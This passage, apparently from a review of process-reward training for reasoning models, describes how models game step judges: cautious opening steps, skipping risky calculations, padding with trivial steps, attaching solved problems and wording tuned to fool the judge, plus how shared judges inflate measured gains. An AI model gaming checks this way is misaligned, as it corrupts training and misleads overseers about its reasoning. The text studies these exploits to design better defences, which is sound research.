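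In the simpler of the two failed versions, the reward was the answer score plus the average step score. A change in the model's behaviour that lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points would still increase the total reward if it raised the average step score by more than 0.1. The model could easily do this by opening with cautious steps. A hard gate would remove the incentive, because the trace that answered 18.66° would get no reward for a wrong answer.

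The failure that Ding and colleagues observed is harder to prevent. They rewarded the proportion of steps completed correctly before the first detected error, so a 10-step trace with its first error in step 8 scored 0.7. The model could avoid the deduction by leaving out a risky calculation and stating only its result. It learned to write the steps it was confident about and skip the others. At first it improved faster than a model rewarded only for correct answers, but its progress stalled.

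A hard gate can also encourage a model to skip difficult steps. Suppose a model gets both the step and the answer right 60% of the time when it writes the step out. When it skips the step, it still gets the answer right 80% of the time, perhaps because it recognizes a familiar problem. Skipping then earns more reward on average if the judge flags fewer than a quarter of the skipped steps. A judge with PRIME's lenient instructions might never flag them.

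In other experiments, models padded their responses. *ScalePRM* (2025), which describes a method for training PRMs, reports that models split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share that were correct. Some also added an already solved problem to their response and got full marks from the reward model despite failing the actual problem. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) acknowledges that its own method, which rewards the correct beginning of a solution, could encourage needless splitting. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), models answering questions about given texts wrote correct steps that added no information. To discourage this, the researchers penalized correct sentences that were too similar to earlier ones.

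A model can also change its wording to suit the check. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with GRPO against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses, so that part of the gain depended on how the model worded its reasoning.

| Behaviour | Effect of a hard gate |
|---|---|
| Safe opening steps followed by a wrong answer | Earns nothing |
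| Attaching a solved problem | Earns nothing if the answer check compares the submitted answer with the reference for the original problem |
| Splitting easy work into many steps | Earns nothing extra if every step must pass, but can still help if the check averages step scores |
| Adding correct but uninformative steps | Same as for splitting |
| Skipping a difficult step | Can still pay if the final answer is correct |
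| Writing in a style that the judge scores highly | Can still pay if the final answer is correct |

The last two behaviours need a better step check. A rubric can require a particular argument, so that a response without it loses points. PRoSFI requires each conclusion to follow from at most four listed premises or earlier steps, which limits how much a model can skip. Style also does not affect the prover's result, although the prover checks only the structured list of steps.

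### When similar judges train and grade

These exploits also make the results of training harder to measure. If the judge that rewards a model also grades its traces, higher grades may show only that the model has learned to score well with that judge.

Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 correct answers have flawed reasoning, and that its judge detects 24 of these flaws and misses 6. Training could reduce the detected flaws to 5 but increase the missed ones to 15. The measured share of flawed answers would then fall from 24% to 5%, while the true share would fall only from 30% to 20%. False rejects can also exaggerate progress. If the judge fails traces with unsimplified fractions, a model that learns to simplify them will get better grades even if its reasoning stays the same.

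Three studies that report large improvements in traces differ in how well they avoid this problem.

| Study | Step check in training | Judge of the results | Human check of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Judge trained on Qwen3-32B's labels | Qwen3-32B | 60 solutions per model |
| Mang and colleagues | Scorer trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks | Gemini 2.5 Pro with different instructions | 859 solutions from two models |
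| Chen and colleagues (PRoSFI) | Formal prover | GPT-OSS-120B | 10 outputs per method |

Chen and colleagues use the most independent pair of checks, since a language model is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a prover. Mang and colleagues have the best human evidence, which shows a smaller improvement than their headline results. The case for FAPO depends most on what a single model labels a flaw.

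Using a different language model for the final evaluation helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In another study they cite, models trained with reasoning models as judges also learned to fool the judge used as the standard, which was supposed to be more reliable. Rephrasing the traces before grading would be an easy extra precaution. If the improvement then disappears, much of it probably came from style.

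People can look for errors that no judge was trained to find, but they need a large enough sample. Suppose the share of correct answers with flawed steps falls from 30% to 20%. Researchers would have to read about 290 correct answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which trace, and at least two should read each one, since even experts often disagree about what counts as an error.

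Auditors should also read some of the traces that the step check accepted, to see how many flawed ones still earn a reward, and some that it rejected, to see how many sound ones lose it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a check's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, because the errors can change as the model does. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

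A formal audit would show whether each translated step follows from its premises, however persuasively the model had written it, but someone would still have to check the translations.

Trusted checks can also improve training itself. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested an exact check on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. An exact check on every 10th training step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse took one on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Occasional formal or human checks might likewise keep a model's reasoning sound after it has learned to satisfy its usual judge. But developers would need a separate audit to measure the result, because the model could learn to satisfy those checks too.
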